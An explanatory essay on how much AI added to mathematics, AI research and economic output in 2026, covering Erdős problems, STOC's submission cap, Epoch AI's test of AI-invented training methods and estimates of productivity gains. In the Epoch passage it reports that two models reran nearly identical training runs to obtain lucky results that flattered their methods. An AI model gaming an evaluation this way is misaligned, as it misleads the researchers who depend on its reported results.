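### Where AI produced more ideas in 2026

Mathematics has no clinical trials, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. In early 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI tools had helped resolve roughly fifty of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to cpwalker. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, solved four open Erdős problems on its own. But of 200 candidate solutions that DeepMind analyzed, 68.5 percent were fundamentally flawed and only 6.5 percent were correct in a meaningful way. A computer can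 easily reject a flawed proof, but most of the solutions without fundamental flaws were technically correct but missed the point of the problem, which is harder to check automatically.

People still have to decide which results matter and explain them to others. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027 it limited authors to five papers each and required a video of an author explaining the work. Its committee wrote that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, but STOC's public list shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of its 99 members. The American Journal of Political Science also adopted a cap, and *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) discusses how AI has made papers easier to write.

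The STOC rules are meant more to ration scarce attention than to keep out machines. The conference lets authors and reviewers use AI, so its capacity to judge papers may grow. The limit also does not stop anyone from posting a proof elsewhere, but it shows how quickly human judgment can become the scarce input, even in a field where computers can check correctness.

Results in AI research are harder to check than proofs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. The models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on specialized chips to invent a better way of training AI. Epoch compared the models' results with a recent human method that neither had seen.

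GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch accounted for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get lucky results that would make their methods look better, and Epoch's researchers had to check everything themselves. Newer models that had probably been exposed to the human method did better but still could not match it.

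This was a single task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. But the result matters because the illustration counts each AI as a full researcher. A thousand systems that each achieve 15 percent of a researcher's gain are not worth a thousand researchers, and if people must check all their work, human time is a fixed input again. *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports that people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

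### How much AI had added to output

Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers had raised American output by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. The additional spending was 1.3 percent of output, but companies imported most of the equipment.

Furman's figures measure extra demand and deliberately leave out any gains in productivity, so they provide almost no evidence about what artificial minds can contribute. He describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, also finds that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and that most firms use it little or not at all.

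### A delay or a ceiling?

A small effect on output could mean either that AI needs time to spread or that something permanently limits it. With steam power, the delay lasted more than a century. Newcomen built his engine in 1712, but *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025) reports Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy.

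Furman expects a delay too. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that perhaps 10 percent of firms had worked out how to benefit from AI, some others had become less productive while they experimented, and most had barely started (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He expects American labor productivity to grow by about 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent, not the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

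Early figures cannot settle the question. Suppose AI has raised output by 0.1 percent and its effect is roughly doubling each year. That growth will slow as the effect approaches its limit, but the early figures would look about the same whether the limit is 2 percent of output or 100 percent.

| Years from now | Effect on output with a 2% limit | Effect on output with a 100% limit |
|---|---|---|
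| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 0.79% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 51% |

For three years the two cases differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is less than economists already disagree about AI's effect on productivity. In the Yicai article, Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, while Ilian Mihov finds no AI miracle in the data.

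Researchers could detect a ceiling sooner by comparing fields than by tracking national output. If regulators speed up trials for some diseases but not others, and new treatments multiply only for the diseases with faster trials, the approval process was probably the limit. If treatments remain rare in both groups, something else must be the limit, perhaps the biology or the AI systems themselves.
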